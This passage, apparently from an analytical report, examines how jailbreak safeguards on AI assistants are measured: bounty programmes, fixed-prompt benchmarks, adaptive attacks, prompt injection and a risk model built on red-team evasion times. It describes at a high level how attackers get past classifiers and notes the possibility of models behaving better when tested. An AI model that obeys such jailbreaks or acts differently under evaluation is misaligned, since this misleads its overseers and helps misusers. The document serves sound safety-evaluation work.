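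The top row changes how one should read the first programme's result of no universal jailbreaks in over 3,000 hours, which came from a prototype that refused almost half of its users' ordinary requests. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in a version of the same design set to refuse very little ordinary traffic, and they reported an average of 27 hours' work.

#### How much thirteen against two can show

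Chance alone could explain the exchange classifier's lower rate. It received 226,000 of the 921,000 inputs, so if the true rates were equal and the inputs independent, each of the 15 discoveries would have had a 24.5% chance of falling on it. It would then have two or fewer discoveries, as it did, about 25% of the time.

Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 discoveries in 993,000 inputs. Under the same assumptions, a result at least that favourable would occur about 4% of the time, so the evidence for the newer family is stronger than for the exchange classifier alone.

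These assumptions are doubtful. One person sends many related inputs, and someone who has found one weakness may soon find a variant. Conditions also changed between programmes. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced half the requests, supplied practice material and paid more for universal methods. These changes probably made the red team more effective and the newer systems look slightly worse than they are.

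The hours spent by the people who found weaknesses show a less consistent improvement. The two-stage system's serious weaknesses took an average of 33 hours each to find, and the production system's single one took 30. The exchange classifier's universal jailbreak took 100, but that is one person's estimate. These figures also leave out the time of people who found nothing. The production system's red team spent about 1,736 hours in total and found one serious weakness.

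The table leaves out the experts mentioned earlier, who worked outside the bounty programme and used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. A novice couldn't do the same, but might obtain a method that an expert had published or sold. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search described earlier, could also generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

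### What the programmes of 2026 ask for

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and named no prize for using several prompts, offering only smaller awards for "partial wins" at the company's discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak.

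Anthropic also shifted its bug bounty rewards towards universal jailbreaks. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks. In the later programmes that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the company raised the rewards for universal methods and lowered them for narrower ones. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 on a sliding scale and distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which depend on the question.

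| Programme | Requests | Requirement for the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (September 2025) | 10 | One prompt, new chat, no moderation triggered | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, continuing (March 2026) | Shared with participants only | Novel, universal and detailed | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 5 | One prompt, new chat, no moderation triggered | $25,000, later $50,000 |
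| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onward (July 2026) | Predefined biosafety challenge | Universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

OpenAI's conditions are narrower than the any-input rule. A red teamer may write the prompt freely, but the same prompt has to work from a new chat and on every question, which mostly rules out splitting a request or building up to it over a long conversation. Triggering moderation also disqualifies the attempt, whereas under the safety case it would only add time to the red teamer's score.

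Clymer and colleagues want developers to offer rewards large enough to outbid novice actors for jailbreaks, and they assume that a novice has less than $30,000. Both companies now offer more than that for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak that works on only one request earns much less, if anything, so its finder has less reason to report it.

Neither company's programme page gives results for 2026, and OpenAI's July announcement doesn't mention whether anyone had won the GPT-5.5 reward. Participants in both programmes sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's forbids them to reveal even jailbreaks that the company has fixed. Secrecy stops successful methods from spreading, but it also means that outsiders can't conclude from the lack of published results that nobody has found one.

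#### Disputes over what counts

Anthropic also had to judge cybersecurity jailbreaks for its 2026 models. Claude Fable 5 is a public model with classifiers that restrict cybersecurity work. When the classifiers detect such work, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026). An evaluator therefore has to check which model produced an answer, since a reply from Opus 4.8 doesn't show that anyone got past Fable 5's safeguards. The card covers both internal and external red teaming of these safeguards.

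Soon after Fable 5's release in June, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. In a later post, the company acknowledged that there is no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity, and noted that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs.

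Anthropic has proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company is working on an industry-wide version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale is based on whether a jailbreak gives attackers more than public tools do, how broad that gain is, how easily attackers could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. Breadth is only one of these four measures, so a method that unlocks a single dangerous task could still score highly on the other three. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks would give someone who found such a narrow method little reason to report it.

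## Tests with fixed prompts or fixed changes

Bounty programmes take thousands of hours of skilled work, and their conditions tend to differ from one to the next. A buyer comparing several assistants, or a developer checking whether an update weakened a model's safeguards, may prefer an automated test that sends every model the same inputs. The test can send the requests exactly as written or apply the same fixed changes to all of them.

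### Why a tester might restrict inputs

Suppose the drinks company's program sends the assistant a request for the Brindle recipe in English, then the same request in French. If the assistant refuses in English and answers in French, the translation is very probably the cause, because nothing else changed. The company should repeat both requests a few times, since a model's replies vary. A red teamer who is free to choose inputs might get the recipe after forty messages that mix French, a cipher and a story about a bottling plant. The company would then know more about what a misuser could do, but not which part of the conversation led the assistant to reveal the recipe.

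The company can use the same approach to test safeguards separately. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing safeguards individually as well as together, because a strong one can hide the weakness of another. The company can run its fixed list of inputs with the output classifier on, then with it off, and compare the results.

Restricted tests are also cheap enough to run after every update, whereas no developer could repeat a bounty programme every week.

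However, fixed inputs don't guarantee repeatable results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack on one small open model and varied only technical details, such as the conversation's formatting and the model's numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the developer's standing instructions. Two laboratories could therefore run what they believe is the same test and get quite different results.

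### Small changes to images

Researchers argued about restricted attackers before language models became common. In the 2010s they found that very slight changes to a picture's pixels could make an image classifier label it differently, although people typically saw no difference. An input that an attacker designs to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example.

A large body of research on defences adopted roughly the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may add a change δ to it, as long as the size of the change stays within a limit:

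‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The score is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong after the worst change the attacker can find. The limit makes scoring easy because a barely changed picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, and a computer can mark the classifier's answer automatically. Tests with fixed changes to a request are also easy to score, because a model that should refuse the Brindle question in English should refuse it in French too.

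Well over fifty papers used these rules, many citing security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that the rules did not describe any real attacker. They looked for a product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes and found no convincing case. A common example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, but someone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over instead.

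They ranked attackers by how much freedom they have, and looked for a realistic example of each:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given item, changed undetectably | None found |
| A given item, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets past both guards and a face-recognition camera |
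| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | An input that unlocks a stolen phone |

Rewording a request belongs in the second row. The any-input rule is closest to the fourth row, except that the payload, such as the Brindle recipe, is in the model's answer.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that the choice of rules mattered by testing a defence that nobody had yet broken under the small-change rule. The defence protected a classifier of handwritten digits. When they altered only the background and left the digits readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a random line across the image also defeated it, usually within about six attempts.

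Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly disagreed, noting that research on small changes can reveal basic facts about neural networks that may matter for security later. He and two colleagues had originally proposed the small-change problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping its solutions would carry over to other problems. According to the 2018 paper, those solutions mostly did not carry over, because the best defences amounted to optimising the score directly. But the paper acknowledges that clear, measurable rules had helped researchers build on each other's work.

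Gilmer and colleagues also considered whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker chooses a method without regard to the defence, the defender can collect examples of it and train against them. A defender who moves first has to prepare for every method an attacker might choose afterwards, which is much harder. In a test that uses a published list of jailbreaks, the attacker moves first, since developers can train on the list before the next test.

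### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes tests of AI systems, has built a jailbreak benchmark with fixed changes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who sends one text message and receives one reply. The attacker has no access to the model's internals and can't continue the conversation or change approach after a refusal.

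They chose the requests, which they call seed prompts, from about 12,000 public test prompts that they tried on twelve models. They kept prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely but most had handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 for each of eleven categories of harm, from violent crime to breaches of privacy, for a total of 264. The reviewers preferred short, direct prompts that would be easy to transform.

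Each system received every seed prompt as written, and then received the same prompts after known jailbreak techniques had changed them. The difference between the two results is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack.

A positive gap means that the attacks made the system less safe. The pairing matters because a system that answers many harmful requests without any jailbreak would otherwise appear vulnerable to the attacks.

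Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download, and analysed eleven attacks. They also implemented a twelfth but dropped it because the automated judges could not handle it properly. Overall, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

This average describes few of the systems well. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Some category results also depend on very few unsafe replies. For weapons capable of mass harm, the unsafe rate rose from 3.65% to 17.85%, one of the largest increases, but the baseline rate represents only seven of 192 replies (24 prompts for each of eight systems).

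Comparisons over time are also difficult, because the test is the same for every model only within one release. The gap fell from 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark to 7.57, but Maple and colleagues warn against treating this as progress in safety, since the systems, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed.

#### Judges that raise false alarms

A group of language models judged whether each reply was unsafe. When Maple and colleagues checked these judgments against human labels, they found that the models had marked 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe. The researchers had tuned the models to miss few unsafe replies, which tends to produce more false alarms.

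The 37.9% figure can't apply to the whole benchmark. If the judges had flagged that share of all safe replies, the measured unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9% even if every reply had been safe, but it was only 18.65%. The 859 replies with human labels were presumably harder to judge than the benchmark's typical reply, which may often have been a plain refusal. The judges' error rate on the main results is therefore unknown, and readers can't correct those results using the published error rates.

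Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and mostly agreed on the final verdict, but only one person labelled the rest.

These errors affect the Resilience Gap as well as the raw rates. Replies to jailbreaks are often stories, code or ciphers, which are harder to judge than replies to plain questions. If the judges raise more false alarms on such replies, part of the measured gap is judging error. Comparing systems removes some of this error, but only to the extent that the judges make the same mistakes on each system.

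#### Systems that did better under attack

Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than at baseline. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations and say their results can't distinguish among them.

The Brindle assistant could produce the same pattern in different ways. It might refuse every message in cipher, even one that asks for the company's opening hours, and so resist a cipher attack without detecting the request for the recipe. It might fail to decode the question and reply with something harmless. Or it might give the recipe in a cipher that the judge can't read.

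None of these means that a misuser is worse off for knowing about jailbreaks. If the cipher causes the refusal, she can drop it and ask the question plainly, so her success rate can't be lower than the baseline. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a defence looks stronger against an attacker with more options, and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. In the MLCommons test, the attacked condition replaces the plain request instead of adding to it, so the result isn't quite an example. It would be one if a reader took the rate under attack as the success rate of a red teamer who can choose any input.

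#### A secret list of attacks

MLCommons does not publish the attacks it used or the transformed prompts, but authorised auditors can inspect them. Maple and colleagues want to avoid giving a toolkit to people who would misuse it, and to stop developers from training their models on the test.

Keeping the list of inputs secret prevents developers from preparing for it, but outsiders then can't rerun the test, so some of the repeatability that fixed inputs offer is lost. JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, publishes its attacks so that others can reproduce its results. The MLCommons seed prompts also come from a public set. A developer that trained its model to refuse those prompts as written would lower its baseline rate, and could end up with a wider gap than a developer that didn't.

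### Average, best and any

Suppose the drinks company tests an assistant that knows ten secret recipes. A program tries five attacks on each recipe, once each, with these invented results:

| Attack | Recipes obtained | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| B | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| C | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| D | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| E | 0 of 10 | 0% |

If the grader makes no mistakes and repeating an attack would give the same result, the average success rate is 8 out of 50, or 16%, and the best single attack succeeds on 40%.

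The share of recipes that at least one attack obtains depends on how much the successes overlap. If attacks B, C and D work only on recipes that A also obtains, the share is still 40%. If no two attacks obtain the same recipe, it is 80%. If the attacks succeed independently of one another, the expected share is

1 − (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.0) ≈ 61%.

So the same assistant scores 16%, 40% or somewhere between 40% and 80%, depending on how the tester combines the results. The average also depends on which attacks are on the list. If the company adds five attacks that never work, the average falls from 16% to 8%, although a misuser can still get every recipe she could get before.

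The MLCommons results vary similarly by type of attack. Averaged over systems, attacks based on role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct attempts to override instructions and small perturbations of the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The overall rate was 18.65%, so an attacker who used only role-play and templates would succeed nearly twice as often as the average.

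Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the meaning of a success rate depends partly on how results are combined. They give the example of a medical trial, where it would be wrong to call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Researchers make the same kind of comparison between jailbreaks when they compare one attack's result from a single attempt with another's best result from many. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because they consider two rates comparable if they estimate the same sort of quantity, for the same sort of attacker and the same definition of success, and if the tests measure that quantity accurately.

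An average success rate is even less informative when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 5%. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working on any request, an attacker who tries twenty times per request will succeed on about 64% of requests, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. If the attack always works on one request in twenty and never on the others, the attacker will still succeed on only 5% of requests after twenty attempts at each.

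The share of requests that succeed with at least one attack is closer to what a persistent misuser could get, but it is too high for someone whose account is banned before she reaches the attack that works, and too low for someone who adapts. For example, if a red teamer notices that attack A fails on Brindle only because the assistant reacts to the word "recipe", she can leave the word out and try again. That new input isn't on the list, so no way of combining the five results would include it.

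### Free testers against fixed attacks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced human red teamers with six automated attacks on the same defences. The comparison used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The humans could hold a conversation with the model, while each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. Up to three people tried each request independently, for at most 30 minutes per person. Reviewers and a language model checked the claimed successes.

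The table gives the share of requests obtained against three defences, all applied to the same small open model.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The automated tests missed much of what the humans found, even when a request counted as a success if any of the six attacks worked. Representation rerouting and latent adversarial training looked almost equally strong against the automated attacks, but humans got past latent adversarial training far more often.

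For DeRTa, the share nearly doubles from the best attack to any of the six, so different attacks must have worked on different requests.

Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the humans with the automated attacks, because the humans had many turns and the attacks had one, so the study can't separate the effect of human ingenuity from the effect of conversation. Either way, the humans succeeded more often because they could do things that the fixed tests did not allow. The study produced a public collection of 537 successful jailbreaks. The models it tested are out of date, and the humans faced no separate classifiers, so the success rates are weak evidence about a protected commercial assistant today.

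The time measurements are also relevant to the evasion-cost curve, because a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that successful attacks take longer. Human testers succeeded less often against representation rerouting than against latent adversarial training, but their successful attacks took less time on average, 13.9 minutes compared with 17.3.

#### Attacks that respond to the defence

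Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave automated attacks some of the freedom that human red teamers have. These adaptive attacks generate inputs, score the results and use the most promising inputs to generate better ones. The researchers chose and tuned an attack for each of twelve published defences. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

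Several of these defences protect against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in text that the model reads for a user. Some address jailbreaks, in which the user seeks forbidden information. One of these is Circuit Breakers, listed in the table above as representation rerouting. The adaptive attack, which was tuned to this defence, succeeded against it on every HarmBench request. The best standard attack in the other study succeeded 5.4% of the time, though the two studies' set-ups differ.

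Nasr and colleagues also ran a prompt-injection competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The human figure counts a success by any participant, so it compares hundreds of people with one algorithm. The human result shows that successful attacks existed, but not that a typical person would find one.

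The study doesn't measure how hard the defences were to break, which Nasr and colleagues say wasn't their aim. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power and, for some classifiers, gave the attack the classifier's confidence score, neither of which a novice would have. For a developer who wants to plot the effort needed to evade a safeguard, the result is mainly a reason to distrust low success rates for fixed attacks. Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers show a milder version of the same pattern, since they did well on altered questions before bounty participants found universal jailbreaks.

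### Criticisms that also apply to free-input tests

Some of the objections to fixed tests concern judging and counting, and letting red teamers write their own inputs doesn't answer those.

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used automated judges on more than five million replies. The two judges gave success rates that differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. A researcher could make one model look safer than another by choosing a different judge. Free-input tests have the same problem, possibly to a greater degree, because red teamers obtain replies in forms that are new to every judge. In Anthropic's first programme, the most successful participants mostly exploited the grading.

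Unequal numbers of attempts are another problem for both kinds of test. Beyer and colleagues criticize researchers for comparing attacks that get one try with attacks that get hundreds, and point out that each extra try is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of useless replies and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who submits 100 useless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. The rate limit described earlier, one submission every five minutes, allows almost that many (96) in an eight-hour day. An evaluator can reduce false successes by having a person check every success, which is easier when red teamers submit a few chosen answers than when a program produces thousands.

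Free-input tests also differ in total effort. One team may be larger, more skilled or more patient than another, and a team's inputs change from day to day. Plotting results against time, as the safety case does, accounts for differences in hours worked but not in skill.

Small samples also make both kinds of test less precise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. Bounty programmes typically use ten requests or fewer. Small tests are cheaper, however, and Beyer and colleagues say that 50 requests can be enough to show a large effect.

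Wang and colleagues criticise the assumptions that researchers make about attackers and argue that tests should prioritise conversations over single messages. They also draw the parallel with image research described above, where a real attacker isn't limited to small changes to a given picture. Their objection applies to the MLCommons benchmark but not to most free-input tests. It applies partly to OpenAI's bounties, which require one prompt that works from a new chat.

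They also complain that researchers assume an attacker can send unlimited inputs without being noticed. In reality, the developer may ban him or fix the weakness he is using. A test that sends each fixed input once hardly depends on this assumption. The assumption matters much more for automated searches and free red teams, which may send thousands of inputs before one succeeds. The any-input rule alone doesn't make such a test realistic, so the evaluator also needs something like the safety case's time penalties and continued patching.

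## Whether free input gives an upper bound on risk

Clymer and colleagues give red teamers free input both for realism and to get an upper bound on risk. If red teamers may do anything a novice can do, and are better at it, then novices will need at least as much time as the red team did. The red team's time is therefore a lower bound on the effort of misuse, which gives an upper bound on the risk. A developer could release the model if this pessimistic estimate is acceptable.

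The argument has four main premises:

1. The red team can do anything a novice actor can do.
2. Its members are at least as skilled, well resourced and motivated as novice actors.
3. The requests are representative of what novice actors would ask for.
4. The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released product.

The conclusion is that misusers will need at least as much time to get past the safeguards as the red team did.

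Fixed wording makes the first premise false. If red teamers must send the Brindle request as written, a misuser has options that they lack, so she may need far less time than they did. Free input fixes this problem, but the bound still depends on everything else in the list.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion holds only on average. The claim in the safety case is that red teamers are more competent than novices on average, so a lucky novice could still beat them. Having more options also guarantees a faster result only for someone who knows which option is fastest, so the first premise gives the conclusion little support without the second.

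### What the red team may do besides choosing words

Red teamers may take the requests in any order. Someone who wants to copy Brindle needs the recipe before she can use advice on bottling, but a red teamer can collect the bottling answers first if they are easier to get. This makes the red team look faster than a real misuser, so any resulting error overstates the risk. Clymer and colleagues describe three less generous arrangements. The developer could hand out the requests in random order, though this may not resemble the order a novice would need. It could hand them out in the order of the stages of a misuse attempt, starting different red teamers at different stages so that the test covers the whole list. Or it could leave the order free but score each red teamer by the stage in which she has fulfilled the fewest requests.

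Outside tools are harder to match, although the safety case allows any that a novice could use. If someone posts a jailbreak on a forum, the red team should be able to find it as quickly as a misuser would. But some useful methods are illegal, such as buying stolen identities to open new accounts, and a developer can waive its own terms of service for a contractor but not the criminal law. Clymer and colleagues therefore have experts estimate how much illegal methods would help a banned user return, and adjust the result. For account bans, the first premise is false as stated, and the bound rests partly on the experts' judgement.

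Red teamers also get at least as much information about the safeguards as novices will have. But a developer doesn't know what will have leaked a year after release. It could err on the side of telling the red team more, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators who can examine the classifiers learn weaknesses that would help attackers if that information leaked. They think legal agreements, limited accounts and records of who opened which files can probably contain the risk.

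CDT and Data & Society, two non-profits that study technology policy, recommend that developers also tell red teams about known jailbreaks. They add that a red team with only written instructions will probably do worse than one that includes people who already know the techniques.

### Skill, pay and conflicts of interest

The second premise is easiest to accept for jailbreaking skill, because the developer hires people for it. It is harder to accept for knowledge of the subject. An expert jailbreaker who knows nothing about soft drinks may not notice that a recipe has ten times too much citric acid. CDT and Data & Society want red teams to include subject experts, partly because many plausible attackers know their field well.

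The bound covers only novices, so it doesn't apply to a trained food chemist who wants to copy Brindle. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that the model could raise the risk above the acceptable level only by helping novices. The evidence for this claim is expert assessment of the model's capabilities.

Motivation seems a weaker point, since a fanatic may care more about success than any contractor. But the safety case estimates separately how long misusers will persist, so the red team only has to match their progress per day. The exception is a method that takes six months to discover, which a team that worked for two months would miss.

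Clymer and colleagues would try to keep contractors from getting bored by dropping those who perform much worse than the rest. This could reduce the diversity of approaches, which they also want. A red teamer who has spent a month on an unusual idea without results so far would be among the first dropped.

The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it selects and pays the red team and wants to release the model. A bonus for raising the risk estimate gives the red team a reason to find more, but it may not be enough if contractors suspect that the developer prefers to rehire people who find little.

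### Whether the requests and safeguards match real use

Clymer and colleagues want the list of requests to cover each stage of the path to harm, in the proportions a malicious actor would need. The developer should also keep the list from the people who build the safeguards, so that they can't tune the safeguards to it. Free input makes such a list easier to write because red teamers can find innocent-looking questions that would produce the same answers, so the list doesn't have to include them all. But free input doesn't help with information that the list leaves out. If the drinks company lists only recipes, the test won't measure how readily the assistant explains how to work out a recipe from a bottle of the finished drink.

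Some real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, so a developer may substitute safer ones. Suppose the red team asks for the recipe for a discontinued lemonade instead of the one for Brindle. The test will overstate the risk if the safeguards protect Brindle better than the lemonade, and understate it if they protect the lemonade better. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer show it trained the safeguards to refuse both requests equally thoroughly.

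Results for one subject can differ greatly from results for another. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies works at the AI Security Institute and co-wrote the safety case. When there are many ways to cause harm within a subject, the safety case recommends testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to innocent use. If users can't jailbreak the model for that task, they probably can't for the others.

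The fourth premise can fail without anyone intending it. Anthropic's first bounty programme, for example, tested an unusually strict prototype, so its results could not give an upper bound on the risk from a more permissive product. A developer that loosens its classifiers after customers complain has the same problem. CDT and Data & Society recommend that red teams work with the same filters and tools that the released system will have.

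The safeguards get extra patching during the test after every three fulfilled requests, because the experts judged that novices can't make use of more than three answers in a day. That seems right for someone who has to try each step before she knows what to ask next, but wrong for someone who wants ten recipes, since she can collect them all in one afternoon and read them later. The tested safeguards are therefore stronger against her than the real ones.

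If red teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the test will also provide little evidence about how well patching works. In that case, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer edit each jailbreak into several variants, give each variant to a different red teamer, and treat the variants as separate cases.

The argument also has the premise that the model behaves in the test as it will after release. A model that recognised the test and refused more often would make the safeguards look better than they are. Part of the evidence offered for this premise is research published in 2024, which found that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A developer would have to check this again for a current model.

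### A larger crowd after release

A red team can be better at finding jailbreaks than the average user and still miss some that a large number of users will find. Suppose one person in a thousand would discover a universal jailbreak within a day. A red team of 50 has about a 5% chance of including such a person, while 100,000 users would include about a hundred. Most of those hundred would not want to cause harm, but if one posted the method online, any novice could use it.

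Clymer and colleagues reply that testing should continue after the model is released. Red teamers keep looking for jailbreaks for months and search the internet and black markets for ones that other people have found. If the developer expects the risk to exceed the acceptable level, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month. The bound is therefore temporary and lapses if the developer stops testing.

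In the simulation of a universal jailbreak, a person halfway through an attempt keeps her progress and continues faster. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. That seems optimistic, since news of a working method could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

### Official guidance on affordances

The most detailed official advice is in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of voluntary guidelines written by the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the US standards agency. Its recommendations on red teaming agree with much of the safety case. Red teams should be independent of the developer and have no conflicting incentives. They should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and the developer should state where the teams lack information about the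 safeguards. Substitute tasks should be at least as easy as the real ones.

The draft also recommends that the developer compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant threat actor, and make up for any shortfall by making the task easier. For example, the developer could give the team extra access to the model or divide a complex task into pieces. It should also consider waiving its terms of service and legal liability, and account for the possibility that the public will later learn how to get past the safeguards. NIST concedes that developers may be unable to simulate a threat actor's time and specialist knowledge, and that realistic imitation can be too dangerous or unethical to attempt.

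None of these recommendations mentions the wording of inputs. The draft notes elsewhere that models trained to decline harmful requests often comply when someone reframes the request or adds text to it. Any attacker can do this, but a red team restricted to fixed wording could not, so the any-input rule follows from the draft even though the draft doesn't state it.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises, an appendix on model evaluations requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out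 a model's abilities, and to match those methods to what potential misusers could do. Examples include extra computing time, tools, further training of the model and prompt engineering (working on the wording of inputs).

This supports free wording, but it concerns how well evaluators measure what a model can do rather than how long its safeguards hold. A developer could satisfy it by testing an unprotected model without any jailbreaks.

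Under the code, companies must also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. Outside evaluators often get only days, and two, including the AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with so little time can show that safeguards are weak, but it can't measure the effort of a misuser who has months.

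### Counting bans as added time

Clymer and colleagues write E(r) for the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. If a red teamer's evasion-cost curve reaches 40 requests after six days, her E(40) is six days. They combine the red teamers' curves into a probability distribution and extend it beyond the number of requests that the team managed to fulfil.

The time added for bans comes from the separate test of the identity checks, which Clymer and colleagues call the ban evaluation. The developer needs to run it only once for a given set of checks, and existing studies may already contain the answer.

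Suppose a red teamer spends four days getting past the drinks company's safeguards and would have been banned three times. If replacing an account takes two days, the company adds six days and records an evasion time of ten days. Most of that time comes from the ban evaluation. A misuser who opened four accounts in advance could avoid most of the six days, so the ban team also needs to be free to open accounts in advance.

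### The uplift model

If evasion takes minutes or decades, the result is clear without further modeling. For times in between, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, which estimates yearly harm from evasion times. It compares the risk with the protected assistant to the risk with no assistant.

Let a be the expected number of misuse attempts in a year and D the expected damage from a successful one. People differ in how long they persist, and f(t) describes how common each duration t is. Finally, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds. The risks are

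R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

where "none" means no assistant and "post" means the assistant with its safeguards. Each integral averages the chance of success over people with different amounts of patience. The uplift is R_post − R_none. (The second equation in the published paper has p_pre, the chance of success with the unprotected model, in the formula for R_none. This appears to be a misprint, since the paper defines p_none for exactly that case.)

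Experts estimate a, D, f and p_none. With the help of capability tests, they also estimate p_pre and Q, the number of requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected model. The red team supplies E(r), and one equation connects it to the rest:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

With the unprotected model, a novice makes r requests in r/Q days. With safeguards, she needs E(r) more days to reach the same point, but her chance of success once she gets there is the same.

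The estimates of p_none and p_pre also need evidence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends experiments that compare people using ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people using the system. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report test results with and without safeguards. An outsider would need both sets of results to check a calculation like this one.

### The same safeguards under two tests

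Suppose a rival wants to copy the drinks company's whole range. She needs answers to 100 requests about recipes, suppliers and bottling, and can use five answers a day, so she would finish in 20 days with the unprotected model. The red team that was free to choose its inputs needed ten extra days to get past the safeguards for all 100 requests. A team that had to keep the original wording needed 100 extra days. The numbers are invented.

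Everyone who attempts this keeps going for at least 14 days. After that, about 3% of those still trying give up each day, so that attempts last 14 days plus an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 30 days. An attempt succeeds only if the rival gets all 100 answers before giving up. If the work takes x days, and x is at least 14, the share of attempts that succeed is

e^(−(x − 14)/30).

Also assume that copying the range without the assistant takes 134 days, that ten people try each year, and that each success costs the company $1 million.

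| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that succeed | Yearly loss | Loss added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 134 | 2% | $0.18 million | – |
| Unprotected model | 20 | 82% | $8.2 million | $8.0 million |
| Safeguards, measured by the free team | 30 | 59% | $5.9 million | $5.7 million |
| Safeguards, measured with original wording | 120 | 3% | $0.29 million | $0.11 million |

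The last two rows describe the same safeguards. The restricted test understates the remaining risk about twentyfold and the loss the assistant adds about fiftyfold. If the company were willing to accept $1 million of added loss a year, only the restricted test would support releasing the assistant.

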